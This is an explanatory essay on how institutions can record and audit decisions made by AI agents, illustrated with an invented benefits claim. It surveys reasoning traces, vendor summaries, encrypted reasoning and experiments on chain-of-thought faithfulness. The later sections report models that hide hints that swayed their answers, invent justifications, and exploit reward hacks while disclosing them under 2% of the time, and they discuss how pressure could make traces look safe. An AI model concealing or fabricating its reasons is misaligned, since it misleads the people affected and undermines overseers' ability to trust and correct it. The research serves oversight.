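# Written reasoning and audit logs as records of decisions made by AI systems in institutions

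## Why institutions record their decisions, and what an AI decision leaves behind

A decision record is what an institution keeps about how it decided a case: the application, the evidence, the rule it applied, the reasons it gave and the name of the official who signed. Courts, tax offices, banks and benefits agencies all keep such records, and people consult them whenever a decision seems wrong. AI systems now prepare or make some of these decisions. An AI system has no memory of past cases unless someone stored one, so anyone who wants to know how it reached a result depends on the written record it left at the time. How far to trust that record has become a practical question for lawyers, public administrators and AI safety researchers.

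### What a decision record is for

The most familiar use of a record is to contest a decision. A claimant whose application fails needs to know which fact or rule went against her, or she cannot tell whether the office made a mistake or what evidence would change the result on appeal. Superiors and courts review records to check whether the official applied the right rule to the evidence, without deciding the whole case afresh. A record also identifies the official or department that has to answer for the decision. Across many cases, records help institutions find recurring errors. A single refusal based on a misread payslip would look like bad luck, but three hundred in a month point to a confusing form, a badly drafted instruction or a fault in the software.

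Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, treats comprehensibility as a precondition of accountability because outsiders cannot properly review, contest or sanction an official action if they can neither understand it nor tell who is responsible for it. He distinguishes understanding the reasons for an action from knowing who is responsible. Offices do supply one without the other, as when a signed form letter names the official but gives no explanation. He also describes high-volume adjudication as a statistical system with rates of error and bias, which an agency can estimate by sampling its decisions and tracking appeals.

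These uses require different things from the same file. The claimant wants a few plain sentences about her own case. An auditor looking for a recurring fault wants the same facts recorded in the same format for every case, and hardly needs prose.

### What a human office leaves, and what goes missing

In an office where people make the decisions, the file holds the application, medical reports or bank statements, correspondence, the examiner's notes, and a signed decision letter with reasons. Files have many gaps, which people can fill. A supervisor or tribunal can ask the examiner why she gave so little weight to a doctor's letter, and a colleague may remember that the office read a rule more strictly until the spring.

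Still, records of human decisions are often poor. Caputo writes that the usual refusal letter is boilerplate that cites obscure criteria, and that claimants often do not know why they lost or what evidence would have helped.

The application, evidence and correspondence stay in the file much as before when a model makes the decision, and the decision letter is probably better written. The signature becomes ambiguous because the official who signed may have read only the result. There is no longer an examiner to ask about the case, or colleagues who watched her work. The office can question the model a month later, but the model will have no memory of the case and will generate a new answer from whatever material the office gives it.

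The results of older office software were easier to trace than those of AI systems. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study from the Washington research institute Brookings, says that administrators can trace the logic step by step when a database query gives an odd result, but that when an AI system suggests refusing someone a benefit, the reasoning may be hard to explain or even reproduce.

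### Models, agents and the records they leave

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a huge amount of text until it can estimate which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next in any passage. It writes an answer by repeatedly using these estimates to choose the next word or fragment. The estimates come from billions of numerical settings that nobody wrote by hand and nobody can read like a rulebook.

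A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out its working before it answers. That working is the reasoning trace, which researchers call chain of thought (CoT). The stated rationale is a separate explanation that the model writes for the reader as part of its answer. In a benefits case, the stated rationale would go into the letter, and the trace would be stored on a server if the office keeps it.

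An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as databases, email or code. In each tool call, the model writes a short structured request that names a tool and its inputs. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) single out this ability to act directly on connected systems as the important difference between agents and earlier generative models. An agent in a benefits office can look up a claimant's wages, enter a refusal and send the letter.

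Researchers and lawyers have proposed several kinds of record to replace the evidence the examiner could give. Readable reasoning, meaning the trace and the stated rationale, replaces her own account of her thinking. It is the most direct evidence of why a case went as it did, but also the least secure, because a model can write reasoning that omits what drove its answer. An event log lists in time order what a system received, what it did and what permissions it had. It can establish that the agent opened the payroll database at 10:42 and never opened the medical report, but not why. A provenance record links a decision to the model version, data, rules and human approvals behind it, so it partly replaces the signature and the colleague with the long memory.

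That last kind is needed partly because several organizations are involved. One company trains the model, another adapts it, and the agency writes the instructions and changes them in June. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that existing documents such as model cards, in which developers describe a model and its test results, only capture a single moment. It proposes a chronological, tamper-evident ledger of events and decisions, from the choice of a model through its adaptation and testing to its daily use. Bengio and colleagues also include auditability, traceable identity and legibility among ten principles for managing agents, though they concede that the practices and evidence behind these principles vary considerably in maturity.

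### The fear of losing sight of institutions, and the opposite hope

Some of the interest in these records comes from a worry that institutions may serve people less well as AI takes over their work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that states and economies have served people tolerably well because people steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because they need human labour and thought to function. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a state without it. Officials use judgment when they apply laws, and soldiers and police officers can refuse an order. If AI systems take over the work, institutions will no longer depend on people in this way, and people's deliberate control over them will weaken too. This could happen even if every system does what its operators asked, as cost, speed and rivalry between states push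 one office after another to hand over more.

The part of this argument that concerns records is the loss of understanding. Human officials have to answer questions, but Kulveit and colleagues write that AI decision processes might be too complex for humans to review meaningfully, and that any review might itself depend on more AI. Oversight boards could keep meeting without controlling much. In the extreme case, AI systems would draft and interpret the law, and citizens could not navigate it without AI help. One remedy the paper lists is to require that AI systems or their outputs meet a high standard of human understandability. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that rules limiting AI's role, such as mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, often sacrifice some of AI's value and so create a motive to evade them.

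*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of this type assume, sometimes without stating it, that AI will keep advancing without interruption while human influence declines. The objection applies to the forecast of a permanent, civilisation-wide loss, which Kulveit and colleagues support with argument and historical analogy rather than measurement. The narrower claim about offices does not depend on further progress in AI, because an agency that keeps no usable records can lose track of its own refusals even with its current models.

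Caputo draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same opacity. He accepts that a model's reasons exist, if anywhere, in patterns of internal activity that people cannot currently interpret. But human examiners are opaque too. An examiner who refuses a disability claim may, without knowing it, give reasons that had little to do with her decision, since people often misreport what influenced their judgments. Written reasons therefore hold officials to account for what they say they did.

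A model, by contrast, can be measured. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network as it computes an answer, can observe which internal features respond to which inputs. An auditor can also run the system on similar cases to see whether changing the factor it cited changes the outcome. Corrections to a model also have a wider effect. A court order to repair an algorithm changes every case the system handles afterwards, while an appeal that overturns one biased examiner's decision leaves thousands of her colleagues, and quite possibly the examiner herself, deciding cases as before.

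An error in a single model is repeated in every similar claim until somebody notices. Caputo's proposal also depends on methods that he calls young and that so far give limited insight into large models. He says his scheme works only if the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the complexity of the systems under review. If auditing costs rise as fast as complexity, the new records become one more layer of paperwork. For now, anyone with access can inspect a model's internals but mostly can't interpret them, so offices still depend on the written record.

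### How much of this already happens

The United States government publishes an annual inventory of its AI uses. The 2025 edition, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) released on 14 April 2026, lists 3,611 uses. Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

Estimates of the growth in reported AI use cases differ. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a rise of 105% from 1,757 the year before, while Brookings gives 69%, which implies a starting figure of roughly 2,130. By either count, part of the rise comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, which its spokeswoman attributed to fuller reporting, with no major change in actual use, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased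 by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

The inventory omits the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also lets agencies group commercial off-the-shelf products together, because listing every instance would be impractical. More fundamentally, the inventory counts uses, so a tool that drafts meeting notes and a system that screens a million claims each take up one line. Such a total cannot show how many decisions about people an AI system makes, or how many of them an official checks.

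Some entries clearly involve such decisions. The Social Security Administration, which runs federal pensions and disability benefits, reports 17 uses in service delivery and benefits processing. Across the government, agencies label 445 uses "high-impact", meaning that the AI output is the principal basis for a decision or action with serious consequences. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that this can be very hard to judge when a person also takes part, and that it is much easier to tell whether the output is part of the process. Agencies presumed another 110 uses to be high-impact and then decided that they were not.

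High-impact uses of AI require reporting on testing, impact assessment, monitoring and appeals. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information. The missing information describes whole systems, and such descriptions are far easier to write than a good record of each case.

### One refused claim

In an invented benefits office, AI agents decide 10,000 claims a day and write about 8,000 words of reasoning on each. The claimant discussed below is also invented.

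A hospital cleaner with a back injury applies for a disability allowance. An AI agent opens her application and her doctor's report, retrieves six months of earnings from the payroll database, and looks up the earnings limit in the office's rules. Her average is slightly above the limit. In its trace, the agent discusses the injury at length, notes an unusually large payment in March, raises the possibility that it was back pay, and moves on to the next point. It enters a refusal with another tool call and drafts the letter. The stated rationale is two sentences long: her average earnings exceed the limit, and she has thirty days to appeal. No official reads the letter before it is sent.

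The cleaner knows that the March payment was wages her employer had owed her since the previous year. She phones the office and asks why it refused her claim.

The man who takes the call had no part in the decision. He has the letter on his screen. Elsewhere in the office's systems are the 8,000 words of trace, a log entry for each tool call, and a note of the model version and the edition of the rules that applied that day. If he reads her the letter, she will hear that she earned too much, which is what she disputes. She won't learn whether the agent counted the March payment as ordinary wages, whether leaving it out would have changed the result, or whether the doctor's report played any part. His supervisor will also want to know who answers for the refusal and how many other people with back pay received the same letter that week. The trace is the nearest thing to an answer to the cleaner's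 own question, if the office kept it and if the text in the file is what the model wrote.

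## How a model writes its reasoning, and which version reaches the file

The text in the cleaner's file may not be what the model wrote. That depends on how the model produces its reasoning and how much of it the developer passes on. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the original and offer customers a summary.

### One token at a time

A language model writes its reasoning one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. To choose each token, the model runs all the text so far through its network. The software then adds the token to the text, and the model runs again on the longer version. Eight thousand words of reasoning take about ten thousand of these rounds.

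The reasoning trace comes out of the same process as the answer. *What Is Reasoning*, a programmer's essay on the mechanics, illustrates this with gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to run. The model produces a marker that opens an "analysis" channel and writes its working there, then produces a marker that opens a "final" channel and writes the answer. An ordinary program detects the markers and sends the working and the answer to different places. The line "Reasoning: low" in the model's instructions makes it write less working, because it was trained to respond to that line.

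Only training keeps a model's reasoning in the channel meant for it. The same essay reports that older models, with reasoning mode switched off, have written their reasoning into a command-line tool and discarded the output. Google Cloud's *Thinking* warns that two Gemini models may still put reasoning-style text in their answers after a customer turns thinking off. An office that disables reasoning to save money could therefore find pieces of reasoning in its letters or event log.

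### Why long calculations have to pass through the text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model needs this text. It is a position paper by about forty researchers from AI companies, universities, non-profits and the UK's AI Security Institute. Its argument starts from the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models.

A transformer is a stack of layers. The calculation for each token goes up through the stack once, and each layer can also use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens. Results never travel back down, so a low layer can use a high layer's result only if the model writes it out as a token, which then enters at the bottom in the next round. The text so far therefore serves as the model's working memory.

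A network with L layers can perform at most L sequential steps when it answers immediately, however long the question is. If it first writes n tokens of working, the maximum rises to (n + 1) × L. A network with 100 layers can therefore perform up to 100 sequential steps for an immediate answer and up to 5,100 for an answer after 50 tokens of working. Each layer can do many operations in parallel, so 100 steps allow a lot of computation. But a long enough calculation in which each step needs the previous result will require more steps than the network has layers, and the model will then have to write out some of its working.

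Korbak and colleagues conclude that on hard enough tasks a transformer must use its written reasoning, and that people can by default understand what it writes. The first claim rests on the architecture and on earlier mathematical work. The second is an observation about current models, which learned language from human writing and tend to use words in their usual senses. A model could in principle give its tokens meanings that nobody else knows. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts the first claim in its *Issue Brief* (2026) and advises developers to prefer designs that keep it true, since some newer designs would let a model do long reasoning without writing it out.

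Models also tend to write out their thoughts when they don't need to. This habit is useful to a reviewer but much less secure than need, because a change in training, such as a penalty for long traces, could weaken it. Korbak and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much of the success of reading traces so far comes from need rather than habit.

### Which cases need the trace

The argument implies that an institution should give traces different weight in different cases. Suppose the cleaner in the invented office earned $950 in five of the six months and $1,550 in March. Her average is $1,050, which is over the $1,000 limit, so the agent refuses. But if $600 of the March payment was wages from the previous year, and the rules count wages in the month she earned them, her average falls to $950 and she qualifies.

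A model may reach the refusal with little or no written working, since it only has to add six figures, divide and compare. To reach the other result, it has to notice the odd payment, work out which months it covers, look up the rule on late wages, subtract the right amount and redo the sum, and each step depends on the one before. A claim with several employers and conflicting dates would need many more steps, and the model would probably do most of the calculation in the trace. For the short, routine claims that make up most of an office's work, the model could perhaps have produced the same decision without writing a trace.

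Difficulty in this sense has little to do with what people find difficult. An examiner may spend an afternoon deciding whether a doctor's letter is convincing, while a model might judge it in a single pass, as it recognises the tone of a sentence. If so, the architecture requires the model to write out the date arithmetic but not how it weighed the evidence. That is unhelpful to a claimant, who can check the arithmetic herself and would much rather know how the office assessed her doctor's letter.

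Developers' manuals describe models that write less on easy requests. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, with fewer for simpler tasks. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a model that skips thinking on a simple request returns no reasoning block. Google's *Gemini thinking* likewise tells programmers to expect no summary when the model reasoned too little to produce one. All three companies charge for reasoning tokens, so an office with 10,000 claims a day has an obvious reason to choose the low setting that Google Cloud recommends for high-volume work.

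A long trace doesn't prove that the model needed one, either. In a Google Cloud example, a Gemini model uses 886 thinking tokens on a quadratic equation that many schoolchildren could factor at sight. The invented office's 8,000 words per claim might be necessary in one file and mostly unnecessary in the next, and an auditor couldn't tell which from the word count. Even in a hard case, Korbak and colleagues point out, the architecture guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears. The rest may stay inside the network, including the part an auditor would most like to see.

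### Four texts that pass for the reasoning

An official who asks for "the AI's reasoning" on a claim might receive the raw trace, a summary of it, the stated rationale, or an explanation a model generated after a complaint came in. These records are produced in different ways, and it matters which of them the office has kept.

The raw trace is the text the model used to reach its answer. Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding only the final answer, so the trace takes whatever form helps the model reach a good one. Korbak and colleagues consider the trace valuable as evidence because it may contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to cheat. However, *What Is Reasoning* describes the traces of open-weight models, which developers publish for others to run, as often long and confusing.

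At Anthropic, a different model summarizes the reasoning, and the model that did the reasoning never receives the summary. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas. An office without the original can't check this, but it can tell how much the summary condenses because it is billed for every token of the full trace. Which ideas are key also depends on the reader. A model summarizing thousands of words about a back injury has no particular reason to keep half a sentence about March, even if that detail matters to a reader.

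The stated rationale is part of the answer, and training pushes answers towards looking helpful and harmless. Some newer Anthropic models also write short progress notes between tool calls for the person watching the agent. These notes belong with the rationale because the model writes them for a reader, and even they reach the customer only as summaries. An office can't obtain the internal reasoning by telling the model to copy it into the letter. Anthropic warns that on several current models such a request may be refused, and if the model did comply, it would still be producing text written for the letter.

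An explanation generated later may have no connection to the original reasoning. By default, OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 do not have access to their reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, so they answer a follow-up question from the visible messages. Newer models can use the earlier reasoning if the office kept it and sends it back to a compatible model, which is unlikely after a few months and a change of supplier.

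A model's reply to a follow-up question is a weak source, even when the model still has its trace. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers left the original question, trace and answer in the model's context and then asked, for example, whether it had used a certain hint. A second model, which tried to detect what the first had done, improved more when it read the first model's trace for the follow-up than when it saw only the new answer. OpenAI calls these results preliminary, and they cover four of its own models, but they suggest that an official who questions an AI agent about a refusal should ask for the trace behind its reply.

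### What developers give their customers

The benefits office's choice of supplier determines which of these texts it can get. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their main models on their own servers, and a customer's software sends requests through a programming interface. The office can run an open-weight model itself.

| Model | Raw trace | Summary | Encrypted copy of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
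| OpenAI, hosted | Withheld | Only on request | Yes, by default when OpenAI does not store the response |
| Anthropic, hosted | Withheld | Off by default on newer models | Yes, with each block of reasoning |
| Google, Gemini interface for programmers | Withheld | Off by default | Yes |
| Open-weight, such as gpt-oss | Available | Only if the office makes one | Unnecessary |

An office that accepts the default settings on the newest hosted models will therefore have answers in its files but no readable reasoning. Google Cloud is a partial exception, because its web console for trying out models shows summaries of the reasoning by default. Its manual first describes the console's output as "the full thinking process" and later as a summary.

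A model may return an empty summary even when summaries are switched on. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a respondent confirmed that three GPT-5 models were returning empty summaries on one of the settings. An office using that setting would have continued to decide claims, but the summary field in each file would have been blank.

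*Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), an essay on a cryptography blog, reports that OpenAI's interface sends customers the hidden reasoning in an encrypted form they can't read. The customer's software can send this copy back so that the model can continue where it left off, for instance after a database lookup. Anthropic also uses the encrypted copy to check that a returned block of reasoning came from its model, Claude. An office could preserve the original text by storing these copies for years, but it would depend on the developer to decrypt them.

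The office also cannot freely pass the reasoning to somebody else. OpenAI's system drops old reasoning if the customer switches to another family of models or to a less capable model, or if a different organisation sends it. From GPT-6.2 on, the system also drops it if the earlier conversation has been edited. Reasoning from several recent Anthropic models works only in the account that produced it or in a linked account. An outside auditor who received the complete file but worked from her own account could not get the model to resume from its earlier reasoning.

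The raw trace is available from open-weight models. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises companies that serve the model through one common type of interface to return the trace unless the customer asks them to leave it out. It adds that OpenAI's hosted models do not currently offer this. For its 2025 tests, OpenAI wanted outside models with complete traces and used Kimi K2 Thinking, a small DeepSeek model and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's policy has since changed. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking and that the Claude 4 models return a summary, so customers who upgraded lost access to the original text.

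The invented office has 8,000 readable words of reasoning on each claim because it runs an open-weight model on its own machines. With a hosted model, it would have at best a summary and an encrypted copy.

### Why they withhold the original

OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* briefly cites safety as the reason for showing only summaries. Anthropic's explanation, also brief, is that summaries prevent misuse. OpenAI also describes its rules on dropping old reasoning as partly a safeguard against distillation, in which somebody trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. A full trace would be very useful to a competitor because it contains the working as well as the answer.

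A less commercial argument against publishing traces concerns the quality of the record. Korbak and colleagues note that visible traces would let users spot problems and report them. But a developer whose models' traces were public would come under pressure to train them to look safe, if only to avoid lawsuits and embarrassment, and that training would make the traces weaker evidence. They make no recommendation either way. The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend public disclosure for the same reason. Its position also suits companies that would rather keep their traces from competitors, which doesn't refute the argument but is a reason for some caution.

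The argument is strongest against publishing traces. A benefits office wants the trace for a confidential file, where fewer people would see it and the pressure to tidy it up should be weaker. Some pressure would remain, because claimants' lawyers would ask for the traces, and an office that had lost a few appeals over a careless sentence would soon ask its supplier for a model that wrote more carefully. Institutions that use traces as evidence could therefore help make them less reliable, and restricting access to auditors and courts would probably slow this down rather than prevent it.

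### The refused claim in four versions

In the cleaner's case, the raw trace contains the passing remark about back pay. Further down, the agent uses the whole March payment to calculate an average of $1,050.

If the office had used a hosted model with summaries switched on, the file might instead hold a short paragraph saying that the agent reviewed the medical evidence, calculated average earnings over six months and found them above the limit. All of that would be true, but an official who read it would have no reason to look at March.

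The two-sentence rationale in the letter doesn't mention March either.

The fourth version is written after the cleaner phones the office. The man who took the call gives a model the letter, the payroll records and the rules, and asks why the office counted the March payment. The model replies that it treated the payment as ordinary earnings because the file contained no evidence of back pay. This justification is sensible, fits the documents and looks more convincing than anything written on the day, and a tribunal might well accept it. But the trace doesn't show the agent looking for evidence of back pay or deciding that it was missing.

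The exercise could still help her. If the man asked the model to decide the claim again and included a note from her employer about the late wages, the model might well find that she qualifies. But that would be a new decision, and he would not learn from it how the agent reached the old one.

If the office has kept the raw trace, he can see that the possibility of back pay came up and that the agent then used the full $1,550, but not why. The agent may have rejected the idea inside the network without writing anything down, or the remark may not have influenced the result at all. To find out how often a trace omits what drove an answer, researchers have to change something in the model's input and check whether the change appears in the trace.

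## Experiments on whether the reasoning trace reports what drove the answer

A reasoning trace is faithful to the extent that it reports the factors that produced the decision. A trace can leave out those factors even when the answer is correct and the explanation is convincing.

The basic test of faithfulness is to run a model twice, first on a question as it stands and then with an addition that shouldn't matter, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the answer changes to C, the remark probably caused the change, because nothing else in the input was different. Researchers count the second trace as faithful if it acknowledges the remark's influence, and as unfaithful if it argues for C without mentioning the remark. They leave out cases in which the answer stays the same, because the remark had no visible effect for the trace to report.

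### Biased prompts and damaged traces

Turpin and colleagues used this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They biased their prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an expert or by arranging a few solved examples so that the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted with the bias, but their reasoning gave a different explanation.

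In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's answer depended on its written reasoning at all by altering the reasoning while keeping the question the same. The model had 175 billion parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts) and wrote about four sentences of reasoning per question when told to think step by step.

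In one test, researchers cut the trace off after each sentence and made the model answer from what was left. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. Reasoning also raised accuracy most on the algebra problems, from 28% to 43%, while on the easiest science questions the model scored 96% with or without it.

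In another test, the researchers inserted a mistake into the reasoning trace and let the model continue from there. One problem asked what share of a population owned at least four televisions, given that 30% owned at least one and 24% of those owned at least four. They changed 24% to 20% in the trace. The model then calculated 6% instead of 7.2% and chose a wrong option, so it was using the written reasoning.

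The remaining tests checked whether the trace helps the model in ways a reader can't see. To test whether the model benefits from the extra computation that a long trace allows, whatever its words, the trace was replaced with rows of dots, which did not improve accuracy. Paraphrasing the trace, which should remove any information encoded in its phrasing, barely reduced accuracy. These results are evidence against either effect in that model.

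Larger models relied on their traces less. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answer of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than that of the model with 175 billion. In simple addition, the trace mattered less as the sums got easier. This fits the argument, based on the transformer's design, that a model needs written working only when a task exceeds what it can do in one pass. The percentages come from 2023 models with four-sentence traces and are probably weak evidence about an agent that writes 8,000 words.

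The invented benefits office runs an open-weight model, so it could try this on the refusal of the cleaner's claim. It could delete the remark about back pay from the trace, have the model continue from that point a hundred times, and compare the results with a hundred runs that keep the remark. If the agent refuses equally often, the remark made no difference. Editing the trace can't reveal a factor that never appeared in it, so the office would have to change the claim itself to test for one.

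### Planted hints and the faithfulness score

The best-known figures come from Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and colleagues, 2025), which planted six types of hint in multiple-choice exam questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the results and repeats the design with twelve open-weight models.

The faithfulness score is the percentage of cases in which the trace acknowledges the hint, out of those in which the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 25% and DeepSeek R1 averaged 39%. Traces that didn't disclose the hint were longer than those that did, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

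A score of this kind needs a correction for chance. Suppose researchers ask a model 400 questions, each with a hint that points to a wrong answer. The model switches to the hinted answer on 120 of them and acknowledges the hint in its reasoning trace on 36 of those 120. The raw score is 36/120, or 30%.

Models also change their answers randomly from one run to the next. The researchers therefore run the 400 questions again without hints, and on 20 of them the answer moves to the option the hint would have named. So about 20 of the 120 switches probably had nothing to do with the hint, and there was no influence for those traces to disclose. If none of the 36 acknowledgements comes from these cases, the corrected score is 36/(120 − 20), or 36%. Without the correction, even a model that disclosed every real influence would score 100/120, or 83%.

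Researchers can also make it rarer for a model's answer to match the hint by chance. *CRoS* (2026) uses open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer. It counts only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, so that an ordinary error isn't mistaken for the hint's influence.

Chen and colleagues also examined whether a model would report more of what it uses after further training with outcome-based reinforcement learning, the usual practice of rewarding only the final answer. Such training might help by making the model depend on its written working. According to Young, the gains were modest and levelled off.

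Their result on reward hacking, which means earning the reward through a shortcut that the trainers didn't intend, is more troubling. Training in which the models could do this made them use the hints more, but they disclosed it in fewer than 2% of cases. Similarly, a supplier that rewarded a claims agent whenever nobody appealed its decision might teach it to refuse people who seldom appeal, and this result gives no reason to expect that the traces would reveal it.

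### How much the score depends on the test

Young gave 498 exam questions to each of the twelve models, once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. A hint written into the text changed the answer in 10,276 runs, and the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and model size explained almost none of the difference. The rate also depended a good deal on the type of hint.

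| Hint | How it gives the answer away | Traces that acknowledge it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Claims that the model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | Attributes the option to a Stanford professor | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Includes the option in tags that look like an answer key | 69.9% |
| Grader | States which option the automatic grading system expects | 77.7% |
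| Unethical information | Presents the option as the result of unauthorized access to the answer key | 79.4% |
| Visual pattern | Always lists the option first | Left out, with too few changed answers |

The models most often disclosed hints that looked like cheating and least often disclosed ordinary social pressure. This pattern is unhelpful in an office, because a claims file rarely contains anything like leaked answers but often contains a colleague's opinion or an earlier decision on the same claimant.

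DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8% in this study, against 39% in Chen's. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that the newer test accepted a wider range of statements as acknowledgement. Scores also depend on how the traces are read. Young's main figures come from a model that judged whether the trace relied on the hint. A second method searched for telltale words first and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of models. It put the overall rate at 82.6%, and it gave Qwen3.5-27B 98.9% where the judge gave 68.3%. A word search would pass a trace that mentions the professor, even if the trace then claims to reach the same answer independently. A single percentage for a model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the hints and the judging method that produced it.

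Young also used a rougher word search to compare the traces with the answers that followed them. About 87.5% of traces referred to the hint, but only 28.6% of answers did. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, which may go too far, since an exam answer can be very short and leaves less room for such remarks. Whatever the cause, an office that kept only its decision letters would lose most of these disclosures.

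*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) provides some evidence that models trained to reason mention cues that influenced their answers more often than ordinary language models do. The difference was significant even after allowing for false positives.

### Omissions and invented reasons

Experiments with planted hints mainly detect omissions, where the trace leaves out something that influenced the answer. The reasons it does give may still be true and may have contributed. A trace can also contain an invented reason, one that did not produce the answer. This can be worse for a claimant, because disproving an invented reason may change nothing, whereas a true but incomplete reason at least lets her contest that part of the decision.

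Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for invented reasons without planting cues in the prompts. They asked 15 models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether film X came out later than film Y and whether Y came out later than X. Giving the same answer to both questions is a contradiction.

One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always correctly answered no, and its reasoning compared the two hemispheres. When the places were swapped, the correct answer was yes, but the model answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In one of those runs, it argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents. Each argument looks passable on its own. In other pairs,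 models kept the same argument but changed the facts, for instance by giving the same film two different release dates.

The study covered 4,834 pairs, with ten answers to each question. To exclude scattered mistakes, Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to lean towards yes or no across all questions of that type, and its errors had to go in the same direction. GPT-4o-mini had the highest share of pairs that met these criteria, at 13.49%. The share was 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when allowed a modest amount of reasoning.

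Claude's 0.04% rate is consistent with its poor score on planted hints. The rate is a share of all question pairs, most of which gave the model no reason to go wrong, while the hint score counts only cases in which a hint had swayed the answer. Claude's rate rose slightly when the researchers raised its reasoning allowance from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens. With the larger allowance, it made up reasons to answer some questions it had previously declined for lack of information.

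It is less certain that these models settled on an answer and then argued for it. Swapping the names might change which facts a model recalls, and a wrong date would then be a mistake that led to the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but favour the first explanation, partly because they could detect some of the lean towards yes or no inside the network before the reasoning began.

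Researchers can also look for invented reasons by deleting a reason the model cited and asking again. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested six mostly older models on 150 medical exam questions and found that removing a cited concept from the question changed the answer for only 23.3% of concepts. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that only about 10% of the reasoning steps made a difference when removed.

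These low figures probably exaggerate the problem. If a claimant earns too much and has also missed the deadline, removing either fact leaves the refusal in place, though both are good reasons for it. Medical questions, likewise, often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. Bolla and colleagues found that cited concepts mattered less when the answer was correct (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%), and they suspect that the model took shortcuts and then justified its answers in clinical language. But easy questions with redundant clues would produce the same result. Deletion tests are more convincing when a model cites only one reason, as the agent did in the cleaner's letter.

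### Whether silence about a hint makes a trace unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the mention test counts incomplete accounts as unfaithful. A network performs many operations at once, and a written explanation has to leave most of them out. A hint might also shape the steps a model writes down even if the model never mentions it.

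They first reproduced the usual result: in three small open-weight models, at least 80% of the traces did not mention a hint that had changed the answer. They then tested whether those traces had influenced the answer. Replacing a trace with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%, so the traces in those cases had some influence. They also adjusted a model's parameters to make it unlearn single steps of its reasoning. In one model, Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

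Another measure asks whether the model would mention the hint if it had more attempts. The researchers generated 128 responses to each question. If n of them follow the hint and c of those n mention it, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen responses mentions it is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With the professor hint, Google's gemma-3-4b reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. With hints in metadata or in black squares that marked an option, extra attempts made little difference.

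Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that traces often omit the hint because they are incomplete. The rise alone is weak evidence, because this measure can never fall as k grows. If each response had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87^16, or about 89%. The difference between the types of hint is better evidence, since it suggests that a model can report some influences but not others. Either way, an office keeps one trace per decision, and the claimant's lawyer can read only that one, even if one of fifteen others would probably have been more informative.

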